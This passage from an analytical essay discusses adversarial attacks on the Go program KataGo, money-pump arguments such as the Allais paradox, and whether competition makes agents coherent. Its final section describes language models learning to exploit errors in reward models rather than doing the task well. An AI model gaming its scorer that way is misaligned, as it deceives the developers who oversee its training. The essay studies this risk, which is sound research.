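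The objection also doesn't save the argument that exploitation pushes agents toward coherence, because if champions are still exploitable after a lifetime of competition, then competition leaves faults in people as well.

### A game with only two results

A different objection is that Go is the wrong place to look for incoherent preferences. A game ends in a win or a loss, and training rewards the program for winning. Circular preferences need at least three outcomes. (KataGo, the adversary and a novice form a circle of who beats whom, but this does not give any of them circular preferences.)

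The Allais paradox, an inconsistency in human choices, also needs three outcomes. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Yet most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million, although the second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a tenth. *Optimized agent appears coherent* shows how to take money from someone with these preferences. The person pays a penny to switch from the 10% gamble to the 9% gamble. A first die roll then either ends the game with nothing or restores the choice between the first pair, in which case the person pays another penny to switch back to the certain $1 million.

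Nothing like this can happen when the only prizes are winning and losing. Poker has many possible results, but all are amounts of the same currency. The objection is therefore correct. These games test whether competition corrects a program's beliefs about how to reach a fixed goal, but they provide almost no evidence about whether competition would resolve conflicts between goals. Such conflicts might be easier to remove than KataGo's trouble with rings if they harm the agent every day, or harder if nothing measures that harm.

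Outside games it can even be unclear whether an agent is incoherent. Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and cannot attend the morning classes. Some set of preferences fits any behaviour, so an observer could insist that the assistant wanted this sequence. Grace replies that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has. Researchers can check these unusually well in KataGo, because its training fixes the goal and its value network outputs an estimate for every position. For most other agents, they have neither a goal fixed by training nor such estimates.

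### From Go programs to other agents

The attacks on KataGo relied on four conditions that may not hold elsewhere.

The victim did not change during the attack. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* points out that a system that keeps retraining itself may change too quickly for such a slow attack to work.

The researchers could also keep retrying without penalty, whereas a long series of failed attempts against a bank or a computer network could alert the defenders. After patching the pass attack, they doubted their method would work and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because they had idle hardware, and a few days later the adversary's win rate suddenly rose.

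The adversary could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Casper describes a game in which prediction alone is enough to exploit an agent. The agent chooses between two boxes, and a predictor assigns a $1 loss to the box it expects the agent to choose and a $3 gain to the other. An agent that treats the contents as independent of its choice may think that picking at random gains $1 on average, yet it loses $1 every round. In Go, by contrast, a perfect player could announce every move in advance and still not lose, so predicting KataGo helps only because KataGo makes mistakes. In settings with hidden information, predictability can itself be a weakness.

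Finally, every game produced a clear result for the adversary to learn from. An attacker who wants to manipulate a negotiator or mislead an adviser may not be able to tell which attempts worked.

These conditions made KataGo easier to attack, but other features of Go should have made it easier to defend. Tseng and colleagues note that an attacker can choose only from a limited set of legal moves, that the game is adversarial by nature, and that Go programs are far stronger than people. A language model accepts almost any text as input, so an attacker has many more options.

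All four conditions nearly hold in one common part of AI training. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The reward model stays fixed between updates, the language model can try answers against it repeatedly, and each answer receives a single score. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* warns that the language model may learn to exploit errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

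Commenters on that article disagree about how much this matters. One argues that new human judgements correct each exploit as it appears, so the main drawback is that developers need to collect more of them. One of the researchers behind the Go attack mostly agrees about the ordinary version of this training, but expects a harder problem when answers are too complex for people to judge, because human feedback could then no longer correct the exploits.
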